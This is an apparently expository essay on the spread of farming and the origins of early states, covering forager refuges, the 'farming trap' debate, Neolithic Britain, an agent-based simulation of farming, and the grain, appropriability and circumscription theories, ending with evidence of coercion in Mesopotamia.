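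The land explains much of why foragers persisted in northwestern Europe's wetlands. According to Archaeology's *How Hunter-Gatherers Persisted in Northwestern Europe’s Wetlands* (2026), the wetlands were rich in wild food but unsuitable for farming. Farmers who wanted dry, fertile soil had little reason to take them. This is to be expected if farmers displaced foragers mainly by growing in number and occupying good farmland. It also fits Richerson and colleagues' argument, which excludes places where farming works badly.

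Conquest is harder to assess. Bowles and Choi think farmers eventually gained a decisive military advantage from denser populations and, later, from states. Neither existed on the frontier when the first farmers entered Europe, so organised armies could not have displaced the foragers there. Small raids could have, and a few killings each generation might matter a great deal to a band of 30 foragers.

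Foragers most clearly chose to farm in places where farming began independently, such as the Near East and eastern North America. Richerson and colleagues find no sign that these foragers had farming neighbours to fear. People on the lower Rhine and Meuse did have farming neighbours, but took up only parts of their way of life. Olalde and colleagues conclude that ideas moved into these communities with little change in ancestry. This looks more like selective borrowing than surrender, though it was possible only because farmers did not want the land.

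The refuge lasted until after 3000 BC, when some of the migrants from the Eurasian steppe mixed with the people of the lower Rhine and Meuse. The locals contributed only 13 to 18 percent of the ancestry of the resulting population, known for its bell-shaped pots. Its descendants then moved into Britain, where they replaced at least 90 percent of the existing farmers' ancestry. Both groups farmed, so a turnover on that scale does not require one side to farm and the other to forage. Some of the displacement of Europe's foragers may likewise have had causes other than farming.

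## Whether farming could be tried, mixed and abandoned

Farmers displaced many foragers, and according to the trap reading, farmers who were hungry and overworked could not go back to foraging themselves. In this account, each step towards farming looked harmless. A family scattered some seed near its camp, stayed a little longer to guard the crop and fed an extra child. By the time the costs were obvious, there were too many people to live on wild food, fields had replaced much of the land where it grew, and few people still had the skills to find it.

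A model by Angourakis, Alcaina-Mateos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Plant Coevolution*, helps to make this claim precise. In the model, people and a plant benefit each other, and the number of people a place can support is

*K* = *PU* + *B*

*P* is the number of plants, *U* is the number of people each plant can support and *B* is the number of people that all other food can support. Tending the plant raises *P*, domestication can raise *U*, and the population grows towards *K*, the number of people that the crop and other food can support together. If people give up the crop, the remaining food can support only *B* of them. If other food supports 100 people and the crop supports another 25, one person in five has to leave or die when the crop is abandoned. If the crop supports 400 and clearing fields has cut *B* to 50, eight people in nine have to leave or die.

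How long farmers could still return to foraging depended mainly on how fast their population grew. If a population starts at the number foraging can support and then doubles, half its people can no longer live by foraging. Doubling takes about 700 years at 0.1 percent annual growth, but only 70 at 1 percent. For farming to have been a trap, its disadvantages must therefore have become clear only after the population had grown well beyond what foraging could support.

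### Thousands of years of part-time farming

In the Near East, domesticated plants rose from under 20 percent of the plant remains at archaeological sites to over 80 percent between about 9500 and 6500 BC, according to the historian Ian Morris in *Stop making sense* (2022). The share grew by an average of about half a percentage point per generation, though Morris adds that the trend regularly reversed. The first fully agricultural communities date from about 8500 BC, so some villages seem to have depended on crops 2,000 years before the region as a whole did.

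Angourakis and colleagues note that specialists still argue about whether domestication was fast or slow. But even fast domestication would not have forced people to depend on crops. The archaeologist Bruce Smith explains in *Low-Level Food Production* (2001) that a seed plant can show the physical signs of domestication within several hundred years of people regularly sowing stored seed. If people stop sowing it, natural selection gradually removes those traits.

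Smith found long gaps between the first domesticated plants and economies based on them. People in Mexico had domesticated squash by 8000 BC, but villages living on maize, beans and squash did not appear until about 2500 BC. In eastern North America, people had domesticated at least four local seed plants by about 3000 BC, but the chemistry of their bones shows that people there came to rely heavily on maize only between AD 900 and 1100. The gap in the Near East was perhaps 3,000 years.

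Smith uses the term "low-level food production" for economies between foraging and farming. People in them managed or grew some of their food but got most of it from the wild. He sets no exact upper limit, but suggests that farming begins when domesticated species supply roughly 30 to 50 percent of calories. He objects to the older term "incipient agriculture" because it implies that these societies were on their way to farming. In his view, many had found a stable way to live, and some never became farmers.

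The Nuaulu, a people of about 600 on the Indonesian island of Seram, got 40 percent of their calories from wild plants and animals, 30 percent from domesticated crops and 30 percent from groves of sago palm that they tended but had not obviously domesticated. To give up their crops, they would have needed about 43 percent more calories from the other two sources. The anthropologist Roy Ellen, who measured their diet, thought they could have done this without much difficulty.

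Some evidence suggests that this middle ground is unstable. The anthropologists Hunn and Williams examined 200 societies in a standard ethnographic database and found very few that got between 5 and 45 percent of their living from agriculture. Smith replies that scholars tend to force mixed societies into one category, either foragers or farmers. One anthropologist, for instance, classed the Hopewell societies of eastern North America as foragers, although they grew maize and at least seven local seed crops.

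The database also covers mostly recent societies, which lived after thousands of years of farming expansion. The lack of mixed economies in it could mean that they soon turn into farming ones, or that they were stable until stronger neighbours took the land. The long gaps Smith describes favour the second explanation. Svizzero and Tisdell (2015), in *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies*, argue that foraging was sometimes the best choice even after farming had spread, and that some groups combined the two.

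### Moving in and out of farming and hierarchy

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow go further in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), arguing that for much of the past people moved freely in and out of farming. They could raise crops without depending on the harvest to survive, because they still ate many other foods. Graeber and Wengrow call this "play farming", and reject histories in which people could not turn back once they began planting.

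The Nile valley is one of their best cases. Between 5000 and 4000 BC, people in Egypt and Sudan adopted wheat, sheep, goats and cattle from south-west Asia, but for centuries they chose to keep grain a minor part of their economy. They herded animals, and fished, hunted and gathered on the floodplain and in grasslands that have since become desert. However, herding is also a form of farming, so they chose one kind over another rather than going back to foraging. They also had an unusual amount of room to move, which shrank as the Sahara dried out.

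Their most dramatic case is central Europe, where migrants founded farming villages from about 5500 BC. The population boomed and then collapsed, as it did elsewhere in Neolithic Europe. In many areas the collapse came between 5000 and 4500 BC. Extensive cereal farming did not take off again in central and northern Europe for roughly 1,000 years. At Talheim in Germany, Schletz in Austria and several other sites, excavators have found mass graves of adults and children whose bones show signs of torture and violent death. Younger women were missing from two of the graves, which suggests the attackers took them captive.

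This shows that farming could fail, but it is poor evidence that people were free to leave it, because the people in those graves did not choose to stop farming. A collapse can restore the conditions for foraging without giving anyone who lives through it a way to leave farming.

Graeber and Wengrow think people moved in and out of hierarchy too. In the nineteenth century, the Crow, the Cheyenne and other peoples of the North American Great Plains spent much of the year in tiny bands without chiefs. They gathered for several weeks each autumn to hunt bison, and appointed chiefs with a police force. The police confiscated meat from anyone who hunted secretly, whipped offenders and killed those who resisted. When the hunt was over, the bands scattered and the chiefs lost their power.

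Morris accepts these facts but thinks the food supply explains them. People needed someone to coordinate a large hunt, and once the herds had gone there was too little food in one place to keep everyone together. Their freedom from chiefs therefore depended on being able to scatter. Farmers would have found it harder to scatter because they had fields and stores to lose.

The Plains peoples are good evidence that seasonal hierarchy is possible, but not that it was usual. Graeber and Wengrow discussed the grand burials and monuments of the Ice Age in their article *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’* (2015). They later suggested that humans spent most of the last 40,000 years or so moving between different forms of society. The historian Walter Scheidel replies in *Resetting History's Dial?* (2022) that this may be true, but nobody could know it.

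Scheidel agrees that people adopted farming slowly, mixed it with foraging and sometimes gave it up, but criticises Graeber and Wengrow for paying little attention to environmental shocks, war and population growth, which made alternatives to farming less feasible. "Even a trap that was slow in closing was, in the end, a trap," he writes. He also dislikes the term "play farming", because getting enough to eat every day was serious work however people did it. He asks how far the part-time farming that lasted for millennia in Amazonia depended on the rainforest's abundant food.

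Scheidel is right that slow adoption doesn't refute the trap reading, and it may even support it. If dependence on crops rose by half a percentage point per generation, farmers could compare their lives with their parents' but not with those of foragers fifty generations earlier. Still, the change in the Near East took about 120 generations, and the earlier ones could probably have returned to foraging. Either they did not notice what they were losing, or a mixture of farming and foraging suited them well enough.

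### Giving up grain in Britain

Neolithic Britain may be the best-documented case of people giving up a staple crop. The archaeologists Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in *Did Neolithic farming fail?* (2012) that cereal farming reached the British Isles in about 4000 BC but did not last, and that people there lived largely by herding between 3300 and 1500 BC.

One study compiled more than 700 direct radiocarbon dates on cereal grains, nutshells and other plant food, and counted how many fell in each period. Direct dating matters because later grains often sink into older layers. Of the crop remains checked, 19 percent turned out to date from 500 BC or later.

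The population grew quickly after farming arrived. From about 3650 BC people seem to have relied less on cereals, and perhaps ate more wild food, although the population was still growing. After 3350 BC it fell sharply. Judging from radiocarbon dates, mainland Britain had roughly a quarter as many people by about 2350 BC as before. The number of dates on wild food had fallen to 30 percent of its earlier level and the number on cereals to 13 percent, and the cereal dates later fell to almost none.

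Stevens and Fuller (2015), in *Alternative strategies to agriculture*, blame a shift to colder and wetter weather, which made harvests unreliable. In northern England and mainland Scotland, wheat disappears from the record before barley, which copes better with cold. The weather may have forced people to change how they lived, but it did not determine how they changed. People on the mainland turned to hazelnuts and moved around more, while those on the Scottish islands grew more barley, seem to have invested more in storing it, and kept farming until their own numbers fell in about 2850 BC.

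In *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, Bishop (2015) disputes that people abandoned cereals throughout the British Isles. She argues from Scottish evidence that the importance of crops probably varied from place to place. Stevens and Fuller reply that only four of her 13 mainland sites certainly had more than ten grains. Three of those four date from before 2900 BC, and the date of the fourth is doubtful. But they acknowledge two barley dates from another site, in south-east Scotland, which may show that a few people were growing cereals between 3000 and 2500 BC. Some people on the mainland probably never stopped growing cereals, but cereal farming seems to have declined overall.

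The fall in population is harder to measure. A population that switched from grain to meat and milk would leave fewer charred seeds even if it stayed the same size. But other studies that included dates from bone and charcoal found similar declines, so a change in diet is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Several things made it easier for people in Britain to give up grain. They kept herds, so they did not have to live by foraging alone. They had eaten a lot of wild food since the beginning of the Neolithic, so they still knew how to find it. Cereal growing declined across nearly the whole mainland, so a community that stopped probably did not have to defend its land from neighbouring cereal farmers who were expanding.

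People began relying less on cereals some 300 years before the population fell, which suggests they could do so by choice. They gave cereals up almost completely at the same time as the population fell by three-quarters. Failed harvests may have caused the deaths, which would have left more hazelnuts for each survivor. Although people largely stopped growing grain, they did not give up farming altogether.

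### A simulated society that does not go back

The archaeological record rarely shows what farmers would have done if wild food had become plentiful again and nothing else had changed. *Emergence of Agriculture in an Artificial Society of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a computer simulation. The agents are neural networks that are not programmed to farm. They start by acting at random and learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

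The agents live on a grid of 900 squares with a pond in the middle. One plant is nutritious but rare because an inedible weed crowds it out. Another edible plant is less nutritious and springs up at random. The agents can move, carry seeds and water, harvest plants and protect an area. Each episode lasts about 25 years of summers and winters, after which the landscape resets but the agents keep what they have learned. A full run has a million episodes.

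When the wild food plant is scarce, four simulated agents begin by gathering it. Over hundreds of thousands of episodes, they learn to remove weeds in summer and to spread water and seeds in winter. The food plant becomes much more common, and the agents move around far less.

The agents learn to farm only if they are patient. In the successful runs, a reward loses 0.1 percent of its value for every step of delay, so food a year away, or 40 steps, is worth 96 percent as much as food now. At 10 percent per step, it would be worth only 1.5 percent as much, and the agents would have little reason to plant. When wild food is abundant, even patient agents fail to discover farming, which would bring them more reward, because foraging already works well enough.

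Hamon and colleagues tested whether the change was reversible by giving their agents plenty of wild food, gradually making it scarce and then gradually restoring it. The agents foraged at first, switched to farming when wild food ran short, and kept farming after it had returned to its original level. This persistence of a change after the conditions that caused it have been reversed is called hysteresis.

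Hamon and colleagues also built a simpler mathematical model, in which nobody learns and people are either farmers or foragers. The share of farmers rises when farming brings a higher return than foraging and falls when it brings a lower one. Wild food plants grow back at a rate *μ*, and people remove them at a rate *H*. In the long run, the plants cover a share *μ*/(*μ* + *H*) of the land. *H* is 1.0 if everyone forages and 1.4 if everyone farms, so farmers leave less wild food than foragers do.

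| Regrowth rate *μ* | Wild food cover if everyone forages | Wild food cover if everyone farms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 44% | 36% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 42% |
| 1.2 | 55% | 46% |
| 1.4 | 58% | 50% |

*Long-run results of the equations and settings that Hamon and colleagues used for the simpler model.*

Suppose foraging is better than farming whenever wild food plants cover more than half the land. (The actual rule also accounts for weeding and other farm work.) Foragers switch to farming when *μ* drops below 1.0. If *μ* then rises back to 1.0, wild plants cover only 42 percent of the land because farmers remove them faster, so farming is still better. People return to foraging only when *μ* passes 1.4. Between 1.0 and 1.4, either way of life can be stable, and a society's history determines which one it has.

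In this simpler model, then, people can return to foraging, but only if wild food growth is higher than it was when they first gave foraging up. The learning agents never returned to foraging, but the experiment only restored wild food to its starting level. A larger supply might have led them to return.

The learning agents are locked into farming, but they are not in a welfare trap, because farming earns them more reward than foraging. Under the reward formula, a ripe crop plant that has had water for half the summer is worth 5.5 units, while a wild food plant is worth 1. The agents that missed out were those that kept foraging because they never discovered farming. When wild food returns, the experienced farmers have no reason to go back to foraging. The simulation shows that a change can be hard to reverse even if it makes no one worse off, so evidence that farmers never went back is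 not evidence that they regretted farming.

The number of agents was fixed, so this result does not account for population growth, the main obstacle in the trap reading. In a separate experiment, groups of more than about five agents usually failed to develop farming, because some ate the crops without helping to grow them. Farming succeeded in larger groups when the program copied successful agents and removed unsuccessful ones. Farming populations then grew to the maximum of 32, while non-farming populations stayed at about 15. If the same happened to real people and wild food then recovered, about half of them could not go back to foraging.

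The simulation also leaves out food storage and genetic change in plants. Stored food would help farmers survive a bad year, and better crops would make farming more rewarding, so both would probably strengthen the lock-in. A colder climate that ruined harvests, as in Britain, would weaken it.

### When the way back closed

Returning to foraging was easiest when crops were a minor part of the diet, wild food was still plentiful nearby and people had kept using it. A sparse population was not enough without good wild food. The first farmers of central Europe settled where few or no foragers lived, which Graeber and Wengrow attribute to the land offering foragers much less than the coasts did. Despite having plenty of room, villagers there could not easily have lived without their fields.

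People lost the option of abandoning farming at different times in different places. In the Near East, most communities had probably lost it by about 6500 BC, when domesticated plants dominated the plant remains they left. In eastern North America, people seem to have kept the option for 4,000 years and then lost it within a few centuries of AD 900, as communities from southern Ontario to northern Florida came to depend on maize. In Britain, cereals spread again from about 1500 BC and have been widespread ever since, although the population continued to rise and fall during the Bronze Age.

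Once farmers had filled the land, few of them could have returned to foraging. Diamond estimated that farmers lived at about a hundred times the density of foragers, so 99 out of 100 would have had to leave or die. A single village that went back to foraging would also have needed far more land than its neighbours, with no more people to defend it. Individuals could still leave to live with foragers or herders while there were any nearby, until states arose whose rulers had a reason to stop them.

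The trap interpretation therefore fits settled, crowded farming regions but not the first few thousand years of cultivation. Foragers could plant a little seed without committing their descendants to peasant life. People became committed to farming when they depended on crops for most of their food and their neighbours did too, and by then nobody could give it up alone.

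## Why the earliest states depended on grain

By about 6500 BC most communities in the Near East depended on crops, but the first states there didn't form until some 3,000 years later. People in New Guinea took up farming at about the same time as the Egyptians and never built a state. Farming alone therefore can't explain why some people came to live under officials and tax collectors. Scholars disagree about whether states also required more food or food that was easier to take.

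### Surplus or seizure

Childe and many before him gave the older answer, that farming yielded a surplus big enough to support rulers, soldiers and clerks. Diamond repeated this in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), calling food surpluses a prerequisite for centralised societies. If this is right, the most productive land should have had the strongest states.

The economists Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue in *The Origin of the State* that states depended on appropriability, which is how easily someone other than the grower can seize or tax a crop. They reject surplus as the explanation because population growth should have absorbed it. Foragers also got better at finding food over thousands of years, and their population grew, but no kings emerged. A ruler who can take part of the harvest doesn't need an existing surplus, because taking food from the growers creates one.

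In the simple Malthusian model, income per head is *A*(*X*/*L*)^0.5 and births equal deaths at an income of 1. If farmers grow exactly what they need and a ruler starts taking 20 percent, their income falls to 0.8, deaths exceed births, and the population shrinks. It stops shrinking once it has fallen by 36 percent, because each farmer then has enough land to produce 1.25 and keep 1. Total output is then a fifth lower, but the ruler collects enough to feed one person for every four farmers. In general, a tax rate *t* leaves (1 − *t*)^2 of the original population.

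In the long run, the tax reduces the number of farmers without leaving them hungrier. Skeletons from before the ruler's arrival and from long after it could look equally healthy, although many people went hungry in between. Mayshar and colleagues add that the population need not fall if the ruler also keeps out bandits who would have stolen the grain anyway.

In one model of why early states depended on grain, farmers divide their land between tubers, which nobody can take, and cereals, which bandits or tax collectors can. A state can survive only where cereals yield so much more than tubers that farmers grow them despite the losses. Farmers in the model are better off under a selfish ruler than among bandits, but this assumes that the ruler sticks to an announced tax rate and protects farmers completely. Real rulers often did neither.

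### Which crops a ruler can take

The best-known argument that the earliest states depended on grain is James Scott's *Against the Grain* (2017). Opie and Atkinson (2025) summarise his reasoning in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation*. Wheat, barley, millet, rice and maize grow above ground in fixed fields and ripen at a predictable time. A tax collector who arrives at harvest time can see the whole crop, measure it and take a share. Dry grain keeps well and provides a lot of food for its weight, so boats and carts can carry it to a capital. Farmers can't avoid the tax by leaving the crop in the field, because one harvest has to last them until the next.

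Cassava has almost none of these features. It is a perennial, and a family can leave its roots in the soil and dig them up at any time of year. A tax collector would have to find and dig up the roots, which rot soon after harvest. Roots and tubers are also about 70 percent water by weight, which makes them poor cargo. "History records no cassava states," Scott wrote, and he added that none were based on yams, taro, sago or sweet potatoes either.

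Farmers have used these differences to protect their food. During the wars in the Netherlands between 1557 and 1609, villagers along the Spanish army's route learned to leave their potatoes in the ground, because soldiers looking for food emptied the barns of grain but didn't bother to dig. In modern Malawi, women living alone often plant bitter, toxic cassava, which takes much longer to prepare, because thieves prefer sweet cassava.

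Mayshar and colleagues accept that it is too simple to treat cereals as the only food a state can appropriate. The Incas made potatoes easier to store by freeze-drying them, though they also grew maize, a cereal. Livestock is easy to seize but takes a lot of resources to keep.

Two of their case studies help in choosing between the theories. In the seventeenth century the sweet potato reached New Guinea and quickly became the staple. Food production and population rose substantially, and people slaughtered more pigs at communal feasts, but the highlands remained politically fragmented and at war, which the surplus theory does not easily explain. In the same century, a leader of the Bushong people in central Africa promoted maize, newly arrived from America, and turned a tribal society into a kingdom. Their neighbours across the river, the Lele, avoided cereals and resisted being ruled. The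 Bushong case is only weak support for the grain theory, because the leader was already there when he encouraged people to plant maize. It may show only that ambitious rulers want grain.

### Legibility and writing

A ruler also has to know what there is to take. Scott uses the term "legibility" for how easily an authority can see, count and record people, land and goods. Mayshar, Moav and Neeman similarly argue in *Transparency, Appropriability and the Early State* that the extent of a state depends on how transparent production is to outsiders.

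In an earlier draft of their grain paper, Mayshar, Moav and colleagues (2019) describe a modern parallel from mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo. When the price of coltan rose, single armed groups took control of coltan-rich areas, and the fighting between rival groups there stopped. Coltan ore is bulky, so miners can't easily hide it. A rise in the price of gold, which they can hide, did not have this effect.

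Ripe barley, like coltan ore, is easy for a tax collector to see, but a ruler with thousands of subjects also needs to keep track of who has paid. Scott therefore argues that early states needed writing to record taxes. The timing in southern Iraq roughly fits, since people there invented writing in about 3300 BC and government records on clay tablets survive from then on. But the state centred on Uruk was probably older, so writing may have helped it to last and grow rather than to form.

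Opie and Atkinson compared writing and taxation across societies that anthropologists have described. They found writing in 21 of 27 states, but in only 16 of 147 societies without a state. Writing was also more common in societies that levied regular taxes (12 of 30) than in those that levied none (5 of 53), though most of the taxing societies did not have it. They counted only true writing, so a state that kept accounts on knotted cords, as the Incas did, would be classed as having none.

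### Using geography to identify cause

If grain and states go together, it may be because rulers made their subjects grow grain. Mayshar and colleagues therefore used soil and climate, which affect what crops people grow but which rulers can't change.

Their main data come from the *Ethnographic Atlas*, which describes 1,267 societies worldwide, mostly as they were in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It ranks political organisation on five levels, from no authority above the local community, through small and large chiefdoms, to small and large states. For each society's territory, the economists used United Nations estimates of how many calories a hectare would yield with rainfall and simple methods. They measured the local advantage of cereals by subtracting the yield of the best of four roots and tubers from that of the best of 11 cereals.

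An increase of one standard deviation in this advantage raises the chance that a society's main crop is a cereal by about 20 percentage points. The economists then used only the part of crop choice that geography explains to test whether societies that grew cereals had more levels of authority. This method is called instrumental variables.

In a simple comparison of 952 societies, those that grew mainly cereals ranked 0.7 levels higher. The instrumental-variable estimate was 1.2 levels, roughly the step from a large chiefdom to a state. It was 1.1 when the economists controlled for continent and land productivity, and 0.8 with a long list of other controls. Land productivity had no detectable effect once they accounted for cereals.

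The estimates are imprecise, and the figure of 1.1 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about zero to two levels. Land that suits cereals particularly well also tends to be good farmland in general (the correlation is nearly 0.8). Cereals have the highest potential yield in about 99 percent of the places studied, so few places have rich land that favours tubers. This makes it hard to separate the effect of taxable crops from that of plentiful ones. The direct evidence on taxes is even more limited, since it covers just 56 societies.

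None of these societies were among the first states, so Mayshar and colleagues also looked at earlier evidence. They mapped where the wild relatives of crops grow to estimate which crops early farmers could have domesticated. They then divided the world's land into one-degree squares of latitude and longitude and checked which squares contained a city from a list of Old World cities founded before AD 400. Of the squares where only cereals had wild relatives, 21 percent contained one of these cities. The figure for all other squares, including those where both cereals and roots were available, was 1.3 percent. This fits the idea that farmers avoid taxable crops when they can. But regions differ in many other ways, and the gap halves when squares are compared only with others in the same modern country.

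### The Columbian Exchange

After 1492, ships carried crops between the Americas and the rest of the world. Before then, the Americas had four of the study's 15 crops (maize, cassava, potatoes and sweet potatoes), and the Old World had the other 11, yams and ten cereals. The exchange therefore changed the advantage of cereals over roots in nearly every country, for reasons that had little to do with local politics.

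Mayshar and colleagues followed 151 present-day countries from AD 1000 to 1950. They scored hierarchy as 0 where there was no authority above the tribe, 0.75 for a chiefdom and 1 for a government above the tribal level. When the advantage of cereals rose by one standard deviation, the score rose by 0.19. Greater land productivity again had no clear effect. Before 1500, countries that would later gain more from the new cereals were not moving towards hierarchy any faster than the others.

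This is better evidence than a comparison of societies at one moment, because each country serves as its own baseline. But the timing is a problem, since most of the effect appeared in the sixteenth century and farmers in Europe and Africa adopted American crops only in the seventeenth. In the Americas, wheat and barley arrived with conquerors who brought their own governments. When the economists excluded the periods in which countries were colonies or protectorates, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

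### What a replication found

Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023), in a replication of the same title, re-ran the analysis of the *Ethnographic Atlas* and did not test the historical or archaeological evidence. Using the original data and code, they reproduced the published results almost exactly, but several reasonable changes weakened those results.

Capping the top 3 percent of values for the advantage of cereals, so that a few extreme places had less influence, halved the main estimate to a size that could easily arise by chance. Dropping societies that did not farm also left the effect of cereals too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Among the remaining societies, those that depended more on agriculture had more complex hierarchies whichever crop they grew. In one version with controls for climate, land productivity predicted hierarchy and cereals did not, as the surplus theory implies.

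Some of the new results support the grain theory. When Cook and colleagues replaced the five-level scale with yes-or-no comparisons, cereals had a clear effect on whether a society got beyond a small or a large chiefdom, but no clear effect on whether it had chiefs at all. A theory about taxation should predict this pattern, since chiefs can manage without a tax system more easily than states can.

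A loss of statistical significance also doesn't show that grain had no effect. But after the replication, the *Atlas* data no longer show that grain mattered and productivity did not, so the case depends more on evidence from the Columbian Exchange and archaeology.

### Grain and states on a language tree

Neighbouring societies often share crops and customs because they descend from the same ancestors. Counting 20 related kingdoms as 20 separate cases can make a coincidence look like a general rule. To account for this, Opie and Atkinson placed 868 cultures from the *Atlas* on a family tree of the world's languages. They defined a state as a society with at least three levels of authority above the local community. A statistical model then estimated how readily societies gained or lost a state, a crop or a practice along the branches. They repeated the analysis over 1,000 possible trees,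 because nobody knows how the oldest language families are related.

| Change | Condition | Rate without the condition | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a state | Grain is the main crop | 0 | 0.07 |
| Becoming a state | Farming is intensive | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Becoming a state | People have writing | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Taking up grain | The society is a state | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Taking up intensive farming | The society is a state | 0.05 | 0.31 |
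| Giving up a main crop other than grain | The society is a state | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Starting to levy taxes | Grain is the main crop | 0 | 0.09 |
| Adopting writing | The society levies taxes | 0 | 0.06 |

*Rates estimated by Opie and Atkinson. They are not probabilities and are useful only for comparison.*

Intensive farming here means irrigation, or methods such as fertilising and crop rotation that shorten the time fields lie fallow. It doubled the rate at which societies became states, but being a state multiplied the rate at which societies adopted intensive farming by six. High yields therefore seem to be at least as much a result of states as a cause of them, as one would expect if rulers made farmers produce the surplus.

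Societies with states also gave up main crops other than grain about nine times as readily as those without. Rulers may have pushed their subjects into growing grain, as the Bushong leader did. If so, grain and states are associated partly because states spread grain.

Opie and Atkinson estimated that the rate of becoming a state without grain was zero, but 14 of the 90 states with crop data relied mainly on other crops: ten on roots or tubers, three on tree fruits and one on vegetables. If the rate really were zero, all 14 would have to descend from grain-growing states that later changed crops. In a separate test of these other crops, the rate of becoming a state was 0.04 whether or not a society relied on them, so the two results can't both be exactly right. The method favours simple models in which some rates are equal or zero, so it is safer to conclude that states without grain were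 rare.

Most of the 14 exceptions belong to the Atlantic-Congo language family of sub-Saharan Africa. Opie and Atkinson analysed the 241 societies in that family separately and found no association between states and grain, other crops or intensive farming. They suggest that the environment may have made grain less rewarding there. Mayshar and colleagues argue that societies living on roots and tubers never got beyond chiefdoms, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as a state.

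The taxation results are the weakest, since only 83 societies had tax data. Ten societies without grain as their main crop levied taxes, despite an estimated rate of zero. Using the tree also means assuming that daughter societies inherit their way of life, but crops, writing and kingship often spread between unrelated peoples. Assuming that the ancestors of the ten largest language families had no states barely changed the link between grain and states. But assuming that those ancestors levied no taxes, though they might already have grown grain, left only a weak link between grain and taxes.

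Grain was also far from sufficient for a state to form. Of the 462 grain-growing societies in the comparison, 76 were states, or about one in six, compared with about one in 27 of the other societies. States also collapsed at more than five times the rate at which they formed, and growing grain did not lower the rate of collapse.

### War, canals and poor exits

Most grain farmers had no state, so something besides grain must explain why some of them did. Peter Turchin and colleagues argued in 2022 that warfare, together with agriculture, drove the growth of complex societies. Stored grain fits this account well because raiders can steal it and conquerors can tax it. But cavalry, one of the military advances that made large empires possible, appeared more than 2,000 years after the first states.

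The newsletter article *The Origins of States* describes research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, who used archaeological databases to work out what preceded the state in each region. Ramparts, professional armies and other signs of organised warfare usually came before the state, but in Egypt and on the Kachi Plain, in what is now Pakistan, signs of conflict between groups appeared only after it. Public works such as granaries, irrigation systems and roads came before the state in every region where early states formed.

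That order suggests people may have wanted governments to organise things they could not manage alone. In *The Economic Origins of Government* (2023), Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring tested this in southern Iraq, where farming depended on river water. In about 2850 BC a river there suddenly changed course, leaving land along the old channel nearly worthless unless several communities dug long canals together. If rulers set up states to extract wealth, they should have preferred land that still had water. If farmers needed someone to coordinate canal-building, states should have formed where the river had left.

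The economists divided the plain into 5 by 5 km squares and compared those that lost the river with those whose access to water stayed the same. Losing the river raised the chance that a square belonged to a state by 14 percentage points, compared with an average of 6 percent, and the chance that it had a canal by 12 points. Records of tribute in the nearest city became twice as likely. Clay tablets suggest that the new governments settled disputes and coordinated work between large kin groups, which did the digging themselves.

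This is good evidence that farmers could gain from a government, but it doesn't rule out extraction. Farmers who depend on a shared canal are easier to control than those beside a river, and Mayshar and colleagues argue that irrigation helped rulers take part of the harvest. The river also moved some 650 years after the first state formed around Uruk, so local leaders already had a model to copy. The study compares places on one plain where people farmed grain, so we can't tell from it whether a state could have formed there without grain.

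Schönholzer and François favour another explanation, which the anthropologist Robert Carneiro proposed in 1970. Where good land is surrounded by desert, mountains or sea, people who lose a war or dislike their rulers have no comparable land to move to. To measure this, they took each place's farming potential and subtracted the average for the surrounding area. The difference is large in the Nile valley and the Basin of Mexico and small in the American Midwest. States formed much more often where the difference was large. Among societies that did not yet have a state, 76 percent of those in hemmed-in places had public works, compared with 20 percent of the rest.

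*The Origins of States* suggests that the grain theory is undermined by the fact that hemmed-in societies were also more likely to build food stores. On this view, grain and states may go together only because both were common in fertile valleys that were hard to leave. But people build granaries only if they have food that keeps, so the stores could equally be part of how grain led to states. Carneiro's comparison of Peru's enclosed valleys with the open Amazon forest is ambiguous in the same way, because Peruvian valley farmers relied mostly on maize and Amazonian farmers on tubers. Mayshar and colleagues point to tropical Pacific islands, where the sea blocked escape but people lived on root crops and political organisation remained limited.

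How easily people could leave does more than grain to explain why states took so long to form. On the Kachi Plain, trade, irrigation, organised conflict and inequality soon followed the domestication of crops. On the wet plains of the middle Ganges, these developments took another 3,000 years. Farmers in both places grew cereals that a ruler could have taxed, but those on the Ganges could easily move away.

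## Coercion and escape in the earliest states

When farmers can easily move away, a ruler is short of people rather than land. In *Against the Grain*, Scott bases his account of the early state on this shortage. He argues that peasants who have enough to eat won't grow extra food unless someone forces them to. He cites the economist Ester Boserup, who observed that while farmland is plentiful, a ruling class can keep its workers only by making them personally unfree, whereas owning the land is enough to keep them once it is full. In Scott's view, the first rulers therefore had to hold farmers in place, and they captured other people to replace those who died or ran away.

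If he is right, many people lost their freedom when states formed, even if they ate no worse than their ancestors. This loss might leave no trace in skeletons, so the best evidence is what officials wrote about their workers.

### Captives and runaways in Mesopotamia

Clerks at Uruk wrote the earliest administrative tablets between about 3300 and 3100 BC, and most are lists of grain, people and taxes. Barley is the most common subject, followed by war captives and slaves. The clerks sorted labourers into the same categories of age and sex that they used for livestock. Uruk also had workshops where as many as 9,000 women made textiles, which the city's elite traded for copper and other imports. That would be a fifth of the population if the city had 45,000 people. Most accounts describe these women as slaves, though some may have been debtors, widows or foundlings.

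| Evidence | Date | What it establishes | What Scott infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of captives and slaves at Uruk | 3300–3100 BC | An early state held people in bondage | Early states could hardly have lasted without captive labour |
| Walls around most towns in southern Iraq | By about 2500 BC | Townspeople had something worth defending | Walls also kept taxpayers in |
| A census at Umma by place, age and sex | About 2255 BC | Officials wanted to assign taxes, labour and military service | Rulers aimed at far more control than they achieved |
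| Records of 469 slaves and captives in a "house of prisoners" at Uruk | About 1805 BC | Officials lent them out in small crews and moved them often to prevent escape | Captives did much of the work that subjects would have fled |
| Bounty hunters, and laws against helping runaways | After 2000 BC | Owners and rulers tried to recover runaways, mostly without success | Flight worried the first rulers too |

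*Evidence of coercion in Mesopotamia, as described by Scott.*

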